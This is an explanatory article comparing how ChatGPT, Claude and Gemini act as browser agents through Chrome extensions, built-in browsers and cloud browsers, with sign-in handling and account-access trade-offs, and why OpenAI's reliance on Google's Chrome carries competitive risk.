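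The extension also works in Edge, Brave, Vivaldi and Opera, though without side chat in Opera. Opera users can still mention open tabs and have ChatGPT control the browser, but only from the desktop app. OpenAI hasn't explained why. *Browser support*, the documentation of an unrelated AI extension, gives a likely reason: Opera lacks a proper version of the interface that extensions use to create a side panel. If that is the cause, OpenAI can't easily fix it without Opera's help.

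OpenAI's list doesn't include Firefox or Safari, which aren't built on Chromium. Linux users can use the extension with Chrome, since the desktop app came to several versions of Linux in August as a public preview. People with Edge, Brave or Vivaldi have the features OpenAI listed for them in August, but they may have to wait for the full chat history in the side panel, since OpenAI addressed its October announcement only to Chrome users.

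### Hands-on tests

Soon after the July 30 update, a TechRadar reviewer tested the extension's side chat for *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs*. The reviewer skipped the "obvious productivity demos" and used it for the kind of browsing they do in their spare time. They tried the three features OpenAI had promoted most: asking questions about YouTube videos, several open tabs at once, and highlighted text. The headline calls the result "genuinely useful."

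That is encouraging for people who mainly want help with reading, but all three features only answer questions. The test also came two and a half months before OpenAI offered tab control to all Chrome users. It doesn't show how often Work puts the right answer in the wrong box, gets stuck on a calendar menu or submits a form too early. A fair test would have the agent fill in the same form many times and count the mistakes. OpenAI's October demonstrations were videos of 48 and 42 seconds, too short to show how often the agent fails.

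OpenAI tells users of the extension to check which account is active before they let ChatGPT continue. Many people are signed in to a personal and a work account on the same site, so an agent can fill in a form correctly but send it from the wrong account.

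## Browsers that belong to the assistant

An agent in the user's own Chrome can use any account that is signed in there, so it may use the wrong one. OpenAI and Anthropic also give their agents browsers that start without any of the user's logins. Adding accounts as tasks require them takes more effort at first, but it lets the user give the agent access to one account without the rest.

### OpenAI's built-in browser

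The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser that opens from a conversation in Work or Codex. The user and ChatGPT share the same page, so the user can follow what ChatGPT does. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can move between tabs, download files, and wait while the user signs in to a site.

The browser also supports password management and extensions. OpenAI tells users to type passwords into the web page, not the chat, where the model would read them. If a task needs a site where the user is already signed in through Chrome, ChatGPT may suggest using the Chrome extension instead.

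Some features are mainly for people who build websites. In annotation mode, for example, the user selects part of a page and leaves a comment, such as a request to move a button, and ChatGPT makes the change. But OpenAI also recommends the browser for ordinary research, and one of its sample prompts is to find three companies that use AI in customer support and collect facts and links for a presentation.

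The built-in browser, unlike the Chrome extension, also supports "site tools," which are functions that websites have been able to offer ChatGPT since August 31 and that the agent can use directly. A shop might provide one for updating a shopping cart, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The agent then doesn't have to find the right button, click it and check what happened, which should leave less room for mistakes. Few people will benefit until many websites provide such tools.

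### OpenAI's cloud browser

When OpenAI introduced the cloud browser in July 2026, it worked only on public pages. It could look for a restaurant table or ask businesses for quotes through their contact forms. But it couldn't accept a password, use a password manager or complete a payment, and a task stopped if the site asked for a login, according to the July version of OpenAI's help page.

That ruled out much of the office work for which OpenAI was promoting ChatGPT Work. On August 25, the company added a way to sign in:

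1. ChatGPT reaches a login page and pauses.
2. A second AI model checks the page and the sign-in request for signs of phishing, in which a fake page steals passwords.
3. The user checks the web address and a preview of the page, and then enters a username and password in a separate form. The site may also ask for a security code.
4. The form sends these details straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's model can't see them and that the company doesn't store them.
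5. ChatGPT continues the task in the signed-in session.

The logged-in session stays on a computer at OpenAI, as Notebookcheck pointed out. This saves the user from logging in for every task, but it also lets ChatGPT return to the account without the password. Hiding the password prevents ChatGPT from revealing it or trying it on another site, but doesn't limit what ChatGPT can do in the account. To end this access, users have to clear the site's cookies in the cloud browser's settings or wait for the session to expire.

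In November, OpenAI took a similar approach to payments with the wallet for its always-on agents, called dots. Once the user approves a purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, the wallet gives the shop a substitute card number, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one. The wallet was first available to adult Pro subscribers in the United States, according to *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes.

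The cloud browser isn't available on the Free plan or on Go, a low-cost paid plan. In its August release notes, OpenAI said only Plus and Pro subscribers could use the browser to sign in to websites, but its current help page describes this feature without repeating the restriction. Business customers may therefore have it too, if their administrators allow it.

Some websites may not work in the cloud browser. Many sites try to keep out automated visitors, and the cloud browser openly identifies itself as one. It adds a cryptographic signature to each request so that the site can verify that the visitor is ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. The site's owner can use the signature to allow or block ChatGPT.

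MacStories tried the new sign-in feature the day after its release and got mixed results. It didn't work at all in Safari on the reviewer's Mac. Some websites blocked the login, and sometimes ChatGPT asked the reviewer to take over but the controls froze. It worked better on an iPhone, where ChatGPT signed in to a simple site. It also retrieved and analysed data from Apple's affiliate site after the reviewer solved several CAPTCHAs. Both logins then worked on the Mac as well. The reviewer liked the idea but found the login stage "still too frustrating." One early test can't show how reliable the feature is now, but it suggests that signing in is a weak point.

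### How Anthropic widened its Chrome extension

Anthropic began with an extension. On August 26, 2025, two months before OpenAI launched Atlas, it gave Claude in Chrome to 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of its more expensive plans. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* show how it gradually let in more people:

| Date | Who could use the extension |
|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers |
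| September 16, 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers |
| September 29, 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waiting list |
| November 24, 2025 | All Max subscribers |
| December 18, 2025 | All paying subscribers, including Pro, Team and Enterprise |

The extension became more capable over the same months. From September, Claude could continue a task after the user switched tabs, and work in several tabs at once if the user dragged them into its tab group. From November, users could schedule recurring tasks, or approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out without further questions. From December, they could start a browser task from the Claude desktop app.

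Conversations in the extension's side panel stayed separate from those in the Claude apps until August 12, 2026, when Anthropic turned the side panel into a session of Claude Cowork. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* gives the example of someone who needs invoices from several suppliers' websites for a budget spreadsheet. Claude opens the sites in Chrome, reads the invoices and builds the spreadsheet. The user can then continue the same conversation in the desktop app and add files from their computer.

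Max and Team subscribers got the new panel first, and Pro subscribers were to follow over several weeks. Users can still go back to the older panel, which is the only one that lets them record the steps of a task for Claude to repeat.

Anthropic has since taken the extension out of beta (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). It would have had little reason to do that if it planned to replace the extension. The extension still has a narrower reach than OpenAI's because it requires a paid plan and doesn't work in Edge, Brave or other browsers built on Chromium.

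### Claude's built-in browser

On August 26, 2026, exactly a year after the extension's pilot began, Anthropic added a browser to Claude Cowork in the desktop app. Cowork had previously needed the extension to work on websites. "A lot of web tasks don't need your browser, just a browser," Anthropic wrote in *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*.

The browser opens in a panel next to the task when Claude needs a website. Anthropic released it to Pro, Max and Team subscribers over about a week, while Enterprise customers could use it immediately if their administrators turned it on. Anthropic recommends the browser for work that people want to hand over, such as gathering research for a report, and the extension for pages they already have open, such as an inbox or a customer database.

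Claude uses its built-in browser by default unless the person already had the Chrome extension. Anthropic told existing users in its post, "If you already use Claude in Chrome, it keeps working and stays your default." Either group can change the default with the "Preferred browser" setting.

Claude's browser has no access to the tabs, bookmarks or passwords in the user's own browser. So that users don't have to sign in to every site again, Anthropic lets them import cookies from another browser and choose which sites to include. Someone could import their login for a supplier's website but leave out the one for a personal shopping site.

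The import has changed since August. At launch, Anthropic left out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless the user chose to include them. (Single sign-on lets an employee use one login for many of a company's systems.) According to Anthropic's current help page, *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, every site on the list now starts out selected. The sensitive sites are labeled and appear first, but the user has to deselect them. Users can still choose site by site, but those who click through without reading the list will give Claude far more than they would have in August.

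Anthropic has also added more browsers to the import feature. Mac users could originally import from Chrome, Edge and Firefox, and can now also import from Brave and Chromium. Linux users could previously import only from Firefox, but now have the same options as Mac users. Windows users can still import only from Firefox, so most of them will have to sign in to each site by hand.

When a user signs in to an account in Claude's browser, Claude can still use that account in later tasks on the same computer. The browser starts with no accounts signed in, but after a few months it can have many.

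Choosing a preferred browser doesn't always keep Claude out of the other one. If the preferred browser is unavailable, Claude tells the user and continues in the other. It stops to ask only if the user named a specific browser in the request. Someone who wants to keep Claude away from the accounts in Chrome can say so in the prompt or remove the extension.

Companies have firmer controls. Administrators can allow the built-in browser, the extension, both or neither, and one list of permitted and blocked sites covers both, according to Anthropic's guide for administrators. They can also forbid cookie imports, but logins that employees have already imported remain until they expire or the employee clears the browsing data.

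### What the press got wrong

Anthropic didn't change the default for people who already used its Chrome extension when it gave Claude its own browser, but several news reports gave the impression that it had replaced the extension. The headline of TNW's *Claude now has its own browser* (2026) added that Claude "no longer needs the Chrome extension," and the article said that the new browser was on by default but that users could "switch back." Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Quietly Cutting Google Out of the Equation* also said that users could "revert" to the extension.

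The headlines are partly right, because new Cowork users no longer have to install anything in Chrome and Claude depends a little less on Google's browser. But "cutting Google out" is a strong description, since Anthropic still develops a Chrome extension and had improved it two weeks earlier.

Both outlets also underestimated the new browser. They reported that it couldn't use logins unless the user entered them manually, and TNW called it "a tool for fetching public information rather than acting as you." They overlooked the cookie import. Their description also doesn't fit Anthropic's example of collecting a month's invoices from a supplier's portal, which would normally require an account.

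eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* (2026) described the two options correctly. However, it wrote that Anthropic "appears to be drawing the opposite lesson" from the failure of Atlas, by putting a browser inside an app instead of asking people to give up the one they use every day. OpenAI had drawn the same lesson almost seven weeks earlier, when it put a browser inside the ChatGPT app and announced the end of Atlas.

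In *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork*, Voorhees (2026) more accurately wrote that Anthropic was "moving in the same direction as OpenAI." Voorhees hadn't yet been able to try Claude's browser and relied on Anthropic's documentation. Voorhees describes the browser in Codex, by contrast, as a tool for developers. This overstates the difference, because OpenAI offers the same built-in browser in Work and suggests using it for general research.

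Anthropic hasn't changed the default since these articles appeared. Its product page, *Claude in Chrome*, still offers the extension to all paying subscribers and says it remains the default for existing users. But Anthropic is merging Cowork with Claude's ordinary chat and dropping the Cowork name. In the merged version, "Preferred browser" is under "Capabilities" in the settings, so instructions from August may point to the wrong menu.

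### Collecting a month's invoices

Suppose a small business needs all of last month's invoices from one supplier. The supplier's website requires a login, and neither ChatGPT nor Claude has a plugin for it. The agent has to open the billing page, select the month, download each invoice, and copy the dates and amounts into a spreadsheet.

With an extension, the user has probably already signed in to the supplier's site in Chrome. The agent opens the site in its own tab group and starts work, after asking for permission if the site is new to it. While the agent works, the user can use other tabs but can't close Chrome or turn off the computer. If the supplier has logged the user out, the agent needs help signing in. On a Mac, Claude can request the login from the password manager 1Password, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. The user approves the request with a fingerprint,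 and Claude doesn't see the password.

The extension is the quickest choice for a single batch of invoices, but it gives the agent the most access. The same Chrome profile may be logged in to the user's email, bank and social media accounts. Site approvals should keep the agent out of those accounts, but it could reach them if a safeguard fails or if the user has approved those sites for earlier tasks.

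In a built-in browser, the user first has to sign in to the supplier's site or, with Claude, import the site's cookie. The supplier may ask for a security code because it doesn't recognise the new browser. The agent then works inside the app while the user does something else in Chrome. The computer has to stay on with the app open. If the user has never signed in to anything else in that browser, the agent can use only their account with the supplier.

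Single sign-on weakens that separation. If an employee reaches the supplier's site through a company-wide login, signing in may also give the agent access to the company's other systems. This is presumably one reason Anthropic originally left such sites out of the import. Such an employee gains less from a separate browser, unless an administrator limits the sites the agent can visit.

With OpenAI's cloud browser, the user can make the request from a phone. ChatGPT asks for permission to use the supplier's site, the user fills in the secure form, and the work continues on OpenAI's computer. The user could turn off all their devices and read the result later. OpenAI suggests using the cloud browser for a similar job, reconciling invoices and updating accounting software.

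However, the supplier's site might block automated visitors. A small supplier is unlikely to have set up special access for ChatGPT, and its security software may block the agent even if no one at the company chose to. The user then has to use one of the other two methods.

| | Extension | Built-in browser | Cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who offers it | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI |
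| Which logins the agent uses | Those already in Chrome | Those the user enters in the app or, with Claude, imports | Those the user enters in the sign-in form |
| Can the user keep working? | Yes, in other tabs | Yes, in their own browser | Yes, on any device or none |
| Must the computer stay on? | Yes, with Chrome open | Yes, with the app open | No |
| Which accounts the agent could reach | Every account open in that Chrome profile | Accounts the user has added to the app's browser | Accounts the user has added to the cloud browser |

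The best choice also depends on how often the business needs the invoices. For a monthly task, signing in to a separate browser is worth the effort if the session lasts. A cloud browser can also run a scheduled task without anyone leaving a computer on. But many business sites log people out after a few hours or days, and ChatGPT would then have to pause and ask the user to sign in again. The user should therefore check that the task has finished.

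### Are OpenAI and Anthropic moving in opposite directions?

OpenAI started with a standalone browser and Anthropic with an extension. Someone who compares only OpenAI's October announcement with Anthropic's August one could easily conclude that OpenAI was moving into Chrome while Anthropic was leaving it.

The companies moved in opposite directions, but each now offers both a Chrome extension and a browser inside its desktop app, and they recommend them for much the same purposes.

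OpenAI and Anthropic treat new users differently. Someone who starts using Claude for web tasks gets the built-in browser unless they install the extension and choose it. OpenAI's advice depends more on the task, and ChatGPT may suggest Chrome when the user is already logged in there. Anthropic's approach is therefore somewhat more cautious for newcomers, although selecting every site in the import list makes it less so.

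The products differ more when the user is away from the computer. Anthropic runs Cowork sessions on its servers, but Cowork has no cloud browser, so Claude still needs a browser on the user's computer. The user can start the invoice task from a phone only if that computer is on. With the built-in browser, the Claude desktop app must also be open. Anthropic's help pages are inconsistent about whether the extension requires this too, so it is safest to leave the app running. ChatGPT's cloud browser works even when the user's computer is off.

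## Gemini in Chrome, the assistant of the browser's owner

ChatGPT and Claude need an extension to work in Chrome, while Google builds its own assistant, Gemini, into the browser. Gemini in Chrome answers questions about open pages for free in most countries outside the European Union. For paying subscribers in the United States and India, it can also click and type on websites through a feature called auto browse. ChatGPT's extension offers much the same help in Chat and Work, so many of the people OpenAI wants to reach in Chrome already have something similar.

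### The side panel

Gemini opens in a side panel when the user clicks "Ask Gemini" at the top of the browser. According to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*, users have to opt in the first time. After that, Gemini gets the page in the current tab by default whenever they start a chat, though they can turn this off in Chrome's settings. They can also add up to 10 other open tabs by picking them from a list or typing @. Chrome puts a glowing underline on each tab that Gemini is using.

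Many of Google's sample requests, such as summarising an article or comparing information across pages, resemble OpenAI's. Gemini can also talk with the user aloud and alter pictures on a page, for example to try out ideas for redecorating a living room. It does less on phones. Thurrott's *Gemini in Chrome Expands to Users in Asia-Pacific Markets* reported in April 2026 that the mobile version could read only the current tab.

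Gemini can also draw on Google's other services, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and YouTube. *The new era of browsing*, the Google post that introduced the side panel in January 2026, gives the example of someone booking a flight to a conference. Gemini finds an old email with the event details, uses Google Flights to recommend a flight, and later drafts a message telling colleagues when the traveller will arrive.

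An optional feature called Personal Intelligence lets Gemini remember past conversations and use information from services such as Gmail and Google Photos. Google promised it for Chrome in January, and Pichai (2026) confirmed in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that it had arrived by the spring.

### Auto browse

Auto browse is Google's counterpart to ChatGPT's Work mode. One of the uses in Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome* is finding receipts for a business trip in the user's email and saving them as PDFs in a particular Google Drive folder. A task runs like this, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*:

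1. The user clicks "Ask Gemini" and describes the task.
2. Gemini shows a plan. The user checks that Gemini has understood the request and clicks "Start Task."
3. Gemini chooses which websites to use and works in a tab marked with an icon. The user can take over or stop the task at any time.
4. Chrome notifies the user if Gemini needs them. Gemini may leave it to the user to finalise a payment, create an account or accept terms of service.
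5. Gemini aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or submits a form.

Google previewed the feature in September 2025 with a grocery order, which 9to5Google's *Upgraded Gemini in Chrome rolling out to free users* described. The user asked Gemini to buy ingredients from a Sprouts store through the delivery service Instacart. Gemini clicked through the site much as a person would. It selected the store, searched for carrots, mushrooms and avocados one at a time, and added each to the cart. It then went to the checkout, where the user had to confirm the purchase.

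ChatGPT normally asks for approval the first time it uses each website, whereas Gemini asks the user to approve a plan. Approving a plan is quicker for a task like comparing hotels on eight sites, but approving each site gives the user more precise control over where the agent goes. Google's rule about forms seems stricter than OpenAI's. Gemini is meant to check with the user before submitting any web form, while OpenAI promises confirmation for "consequential" actions, and it isn't entirely clear which actions count.

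*Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) calls auto browse "cloud-based," which could mislead readers. Gemini's model runs on Google's servers, as ChatGPT's runs on OpenAI's, but Gemini acts in the tabs of the user's own Chrome.

Google also has a cloud browser, which is part of Gemini Spark, a personal agent it launched in May 2026. In July, Spark also became able to use Chrome on the user's computer, including logged-in accounts and saved passwords, as Li reported in *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome to auto browse*. Google and OpenAI therefore both have an agent that can work either on a remote computer or in the user's Chrome.

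### Who can use it

Google made Gemini in Chrome free in the United States before taking it to other countries. *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* (Rijo, 2026) lists many of those countries, and *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) gives the launch date of auto browse. *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East* (Dent, 2026) reports the expansion to those two regions and Africa, and *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India* (Cubbins, 2026) reports the October expansion in India.

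| Date | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Subscribers to AI Pro and AI Ultra, Google's more expensive AI plans |
| September 18, 2025 | All Windows and Mac users in the United States with Chrome set to English |
| January 28, 2026 | Auto browse: AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States |
| March 2026 | Canada, India and New Zealand |
| April 20, 2026 | Australia, Japan, South Korea and four other countries in the region |
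| June 10, 2026 | Latin America, the Middle East and Africa |
| July 14, 2026 | The United Kingdom, on computers |
| August 18, 2026 | All Android users in the United States, with auto browse for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers |
| October 2026 | India: Gemini in Chrome on Android and auto browse on computers |
| December 3, 2026 | Auto browse: subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India |

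Some reports are unclear about when auto browse launched. Rijo's account could suggest that it arrived with the British launch in July, when it was already almost six months old. Google's announcement of that launch, *We’re expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K* (Dsilva, 2026), doesn't mention auto browse. McNeal dates auto browse on Android to May, but *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026) presented it as new in the United States in August. Google may have announced it in May and taken three months to release it to everyone.

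As of early December, the side panel is free and auto browse requires a subscription. Google sells AI Plus in more than 160 countries and territories but offers auto browse to AI Plus subscribers in only two. People under 18 can't use auto browse anywhere, and it doesn't work on iPhones or iPads. Google's help page lists a daily limit of 20 auto browse requests for AI Pro subscribers and 200 for Ultra subscribers, but doesn't list one for AI Plus.

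Google's list of places where adults can use Gemini in Chrome includes the United Kingdom, Serbia and Ukraine, but not Norway, Switzerland or any member of the European Union. Google gives no reason there. People in the missing countries can use Chrome and, apparently, OpenAI's extension, since the Codex version has already reached them. For now, ChatGPT doesn't compete with a built-in Gemini in some of the world's richest markets.

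Workplaces may be another gap. Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a guide for administrators, said that auto browse wasn't available to "managed users," meaning people whose accounts or browsers an organisation controls. The guide seems to date from before the June expansion, so Google may have changed this. It already described policies for allowing and blocking auto browse on particular websites, which suggests that Google planned to offer the feature to workplaces.

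### How many people use it

Google has published user numbers for the Gemini app, but they don't cover Gemini in Chrome. Pichai put the app at 950 million monthly users in July (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026), and Rijo reported that it passed 1 billion in October (*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Pichai gave no figure for Gemini in Chrome in his spring or July remarks.

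Chrome has roughly 3 billion users, but that figure doesn't show how many of them use Gemini. On November 12, 2026, Google published a two-step guide to asking Gemini about a web page. Rijo noted that this was nearly 14 months after the feature became free in the United States. Google may have wanted to reach holiday shoppers, since the guide's only picture showed Gemini summarising reviews of a sleeping bag. It may also have explained such a basic feature so late because it found that many people don't use it.

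### What Google gains from owning the browser

Google's most obvious advantage is that Chrome users already have Gemini. A person who wants ChatGPT in Chrome has to find the right extension, accept alarming permissions and, for some tasks, install a desktop app. Users still have to sign in to Chrome and opt in to Gemini, but that takes much less effort.

Gemini is also visible by default. *Gemini in Chrome is expanding to even more desktop users* (Gangwar, 2026), written when the feature reached Britain, describes an "Ask Gemini" button in the top-right corner of the browser. Once the user opts in, Gemini also appears in the Mac menu bar or the Windows system tray, though people can hide it in all these places. In March, Google (2026) told administrators of Workspace, its office software for organisations, that the feature was on unless they had already turned it off.

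These advantages of distribution may matter more than the technical ones, even though they don't make Gemini better at any task. OpenAI closed Atlas partly because people wouldn't change browsers. Installing an extension is much easier, but many people will still prefer the assistant already in Chrome if it's good enough.

Saved passwords give Gemini a technical advantage. With the user's permission, Gemini can have Google Password Manager sign in to a website. Google says the password manager doesn't share the passwords with Gemini, and users can review the list of sites and withdraw permission. This is most useful when a website has logged the user out, because ChatGPT's extension can use an account that is still signed in without needing a password.

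Other companies can partly make up for this by working with outside password managers. Claude's extension, for example, can already request a login from 1Password on a Mac. But that doesn't help the many people who keep their passwords in Chrome. Google describes sign-in through its own password manager as a feature of Gemini and mentions no equivalent for rival assistants.

Google has also connected Gemini to autofill, which enters a person's name, address or card number in a form. Since October 28, 2026, Chrome has been able to suggest information from the user's Gmail as well, according to *Google Chrome rolling out ‘Suggested by Gemini’ autofill* (Li, 2026). This could be more useful to most people than an agent. Someone who needs a booking number from an old email can accept a suggestion without having to describe the task to an agent or check its plan.

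The links to Gmail, Calendar and Drive come from the user's Google account rather than from Chrome. Google could offer them in any browser and already offers them in the Gemini app. ChatGPT can reach some of the same information through plugins or by reading Gmail in an open tab, but Google's connection can give Gemini more. For example, if the user shares a tab with a long Google Doc, Gemini may fetch the whole document from the user's account instead of relying on what the tab contains. These links are of little use to someone whose employer uses Microsoft's email and documents.

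Most of Gemini's abilities have close equivalents in OpenAI's extension, which also has a side panel, reads several tabs, clicks, types and can consult the browsing history. Sign-in through Google Password Manager is the function most likely to be unavailable to any extension, but this is hard to confirm because Google's help pages don't compare Gemini with extensions.

Chrome also uses a special icon in the browsing history to mark sites that Gemini has visited, which makes it easier to check afterwards what the agent did. ChatGPT's tab groups show which tabs it is using but don't leave the same record once the user closes them.

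Chrome's support for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard that lets agents shop, is less likely to stay exclusive. Google developed the protocol with companies including Shopify, Etsy and Target and made it an open standard, so other agents should be able to adopt it. Based on the available documentation, Google's technical lead inside Chrome looks fairly small, at least while Google lets extensions keep their current permissions.

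### What ChatGPT brings to Chrome

ChatGPT's main advantage is that many people already prefer it. Rijo cites figures from the research firm Comscore on the prompts that Americans sent to seven AI assistants in 2026:

| Share of US prompts | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini | 17% | 30% |

ChatGPT's lead over Gemini shrank from 53 percentage points to 20 in five months, according to Comscore. Comscore didn't disclose its sample size or margin of error, and the figures aren't specific to browsers. They still suggest that OpenAI has many users to whom it can offer the extension, and reason to do so quickly.

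Those people have also told ChatGPT a lot about themselves. In OpenAI's sofa-shopping example, Gangwar reports, ChatGPT ranks the listings using all the information it has about the user. A user who has already discussed the size of their living room and their two cats doesn't have to explain them again. Gemini can do the same with its own past conversations, so the more useful assistant will often be the one the person has talked to for longer. For now, that is probably ChatGPT.

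OpenAI also appears to offer browser control to more people than Google does. Google charges for auto browse, whereas free ChatGPT users can probably control tabs through Work. For example, a free user in Canada can ask Gemini about a form but can't have Gemini fill it in. ChatGPT may be able to do both, within the free plan's limits.

ChatGPT's extension works in four browsers besides Chrome, so a person who uses Edge at work and Chrome at home can have the same assistant and conversations in both. The Gemini app and website also work outside Chrome, and Spark has its remote browser and a Mac app. But auto browse needs Chrome, and Google has little reason to improve a competitor's browser.

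| | ChatGPT's extension | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Install it and accept its permissions; tab control may also need the desktop app | Sign in to Chrome and opt in |
| Who can have it act on websites | Probably users on every plan | Paying subscribers in the United States and India |
| If a site has logged the user out | The user normally signs in again | Google Password Manager can sign in, with permission |
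| Personal information it can use | ChatGPT history and plugins | Gemini history and Google services |
| Available in the European Union | Apparently | No |
| Works in other browsers | Yes, in four others | No |

### Which one works better

Reviews and news reports show that the two assistants have similar functions, but don't show which works better. Pal (2026), in *ChatGPT is coming for one of Google’s smartest Chrome features*, presented OpenAI's side panel in July as a challenge to Gemini's, with summaries, explanations and automated tasks, but compared the assistants' features without comparing their results. TechRadar's hands-on test in the summer covered ChatGPT's side chat and didn't score it against Gemini on the same tasks.

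Google's evidence for auto browse is mostly anecdotal. McNeal reports that Jacob Bank, the Google vice president who announced the December expansion, described using it to complete a school lottery form of more than 10 pages. That is harder than the tasks in most demonstrations, but we can't tell from one success by a Google executive how often the feature fails. Google warns users that Gemini might click the wrong button, order the wrong quantity or report that it has finished a task when it hasn't.

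Any fair test of the two agents would have to account for personal information. A reviewer using new accounts could compare how well the agents click and type, but would leave out the old conversations and emails that both companies promote as a reason to use their assistant.

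## The risk of depending on Google's browser

The Chrome extension gives ChatGPT access to users' open tabs, but Google can restrict or remove that access. The case against OpenAI's choice is that Google decides what extensions may do in Chrome and has a reason to hinder ChatGPT's, because Gemini competes with ChatGPT. The case also assumes that courts and regulators would do little to stop Google, at least quickly, and that OpenAI, having closed Atlas, would have no equally good alternative to offer its users. The argument needs all four claims, and some are much stronger than others.

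### What Google can change

OpenAI says in its manual that Chrome's permissions "make the extension capable of operating browser workflows." Google defines those permissions and writes the code that implements them. It also runs the Chrome Web Store, which reviews extensions and can remove them. Google could therefore restrict ChatGPT in several ways, some much less visible than a ban.

| Possible change | Effect on ChatGPT's extension | Who else would notice |
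|---|---|---|
| Restrict the page debugger | ChatGPT would have to click and type by cruder means, which some websites ignore | Other AI agents and tools for web developers |
| Restrict native messaging | The extension would lose its link to the desktop app | Some password managers |
| Add warnings or permission requests | Fewer people would install the extension or keep using it | Makers of extensions with similar permissions |
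| Remove the extension from the store | New users would struggle to install it | People who use the store with other browsers |
| Keep new functions for Gemini | ChatGPT would work as before but fall behind | Makers of competing assistants |

The best-known precedent is Manifest V3, a set of rules for extensions that Google proposed in 2018 and introduced in January 2021. Previously, an ad blocker could examine each request a web page made and decide whether to block it. Manifest V3 took this ability away from ordinary extensions. An ad blocker now has to give Chrome a list of filtering rules, and Chrome does the blocking. Google also limited how many rules the list can contain.

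Google said the new system would improve security, privacy and speed. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that Google earns most of its money from advertising. Google stopped accepting new extensions of the old type in its store in January 2022 and began turning off existing ones for ordinary users in October 2024. The last exemption, for companies, ended in mid-2025. The full version of uBlock Origin, an ad blocker with more than 30 million Chrome users, stopped working there. Its developer offers uBlock Origin Lite, which follows the new rules but can do less.

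Still, when Lukic and Papadopoulos, researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt, compared old and new versions of four popular ad blockers in 2025, they found no statistically significant loss of effectiveness. Developers also had nearly six years between the proposal and the first shutdowns, and after they complained, Google postponed deadlines and raised the limits on filtering rules. Manifest V3 is good evidence that Google will remove a function that tens of millions of people rely on, but weaker evidence that it would do so suddenly or that a well-funded developer couldn't adapt.

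Manifest V3 also requires extensions to contain their own program logic rather than download it later, which is more directly relevant to agents. As of 2025, Google's store policy also banned extensions from fetching complex commands from a server and interpreting them, even if the commands arrived as data. This is close to how an AI agent works, since its model sends the extension one instruction after another. The policy made an exception for code that runs through the page debugger. If Google narrowed that exception, it could put agents in breach of the rules without changing Chrome.

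Google gave much shorter notice when it withdrew a service from other browsers in 2021. That January, it announced that from March 15 only Chrome could use Chrome sync, which copies bookmarks, passwords and other data between a user's devices. Google said it had found other Chromium-based browsers using features meant only for Chrome. People who used plain Chromium, mostly on Linux, kept the data on their computers but could no longer sync it through a Google account. Some volunteers who prepared Chromium for Linux considered stopping.

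The change barely affected Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi because their makers already ran their own sync services. It mostly hurt people who relied on something Google had never promised them. OpenAI is in a better position, since Google publishes the interfaces that extensions use and invites developers to build on them. But Google can still withdraw a published interface, as it did with one that ad blockers relied on.

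### Google's motive

Google has its search advertising to protect as well as Gemini. When someone asks ChatGPT about the page they're viewing instead of typing a search, Google loses a chance to show an advertisement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in the government's case over Google's search monopoly, cites the trial court's finding that AI products pose "a potential threat to Google's dominance."

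Google has also used its existing products to promote its AI. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication about competition, argues that Google's control of distribution explains much of how Gemini caught up with ChatGPT and Claude. Google put AI Overviews, which are short generated answers, at the top of its search results, and by May 2026 more than 43% of searches returned one. This shows that Google is willing to favour its own assistant. Deliberately making a competitor's assistant worse would be a further step, and the article's argument doesn't depend on Google doing that.

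Google also has reasons not to interfere with ChatGPT's extension. People who use ChatGPT in Chrome still send most ordinary searches to Google, unless they have changed the default. If Google broke the extension and they moved to Edge, Google could lose those searches. The Justice Department says Google was paying more than $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in other companies' browsers, such as Safari, and on their devices. Google should therefore be reluctant to drive people out of Chrome, where it doesn't have to pay another company for their searches.

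A ban would also be badly timed. In January 2026, Google argued in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026) that the court had failed to account for "intense competition" from established companies and "well-funded start-ups." OpenAI is the obvious example of such a start-up. If Google forced ChatGPT out of Chrome while making that argument to an appeals court, the government would have a strong counterargument.

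That restraint may not last beyond the case, and it hardly applies to small changes. Google could require extra confirmation before any extension controls a page and give a sincere security reason, since agents in signed-in browsers are risky. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google was protecting users or Gemini, and it could well be doing both.

### The American search case

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, mainly by paying to be the exclusive default search engine. The Justice Department then tried to make Google sell Chrome by asking Mehta to order it.

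In April 2025, six months before OpenAI launched Atlas, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome if the court forced Google to sell it. He said that ChatGPT already had a Chrome extension, but that OpenAI could offer a better product if it could build ChatGPT more deeply into the browser.

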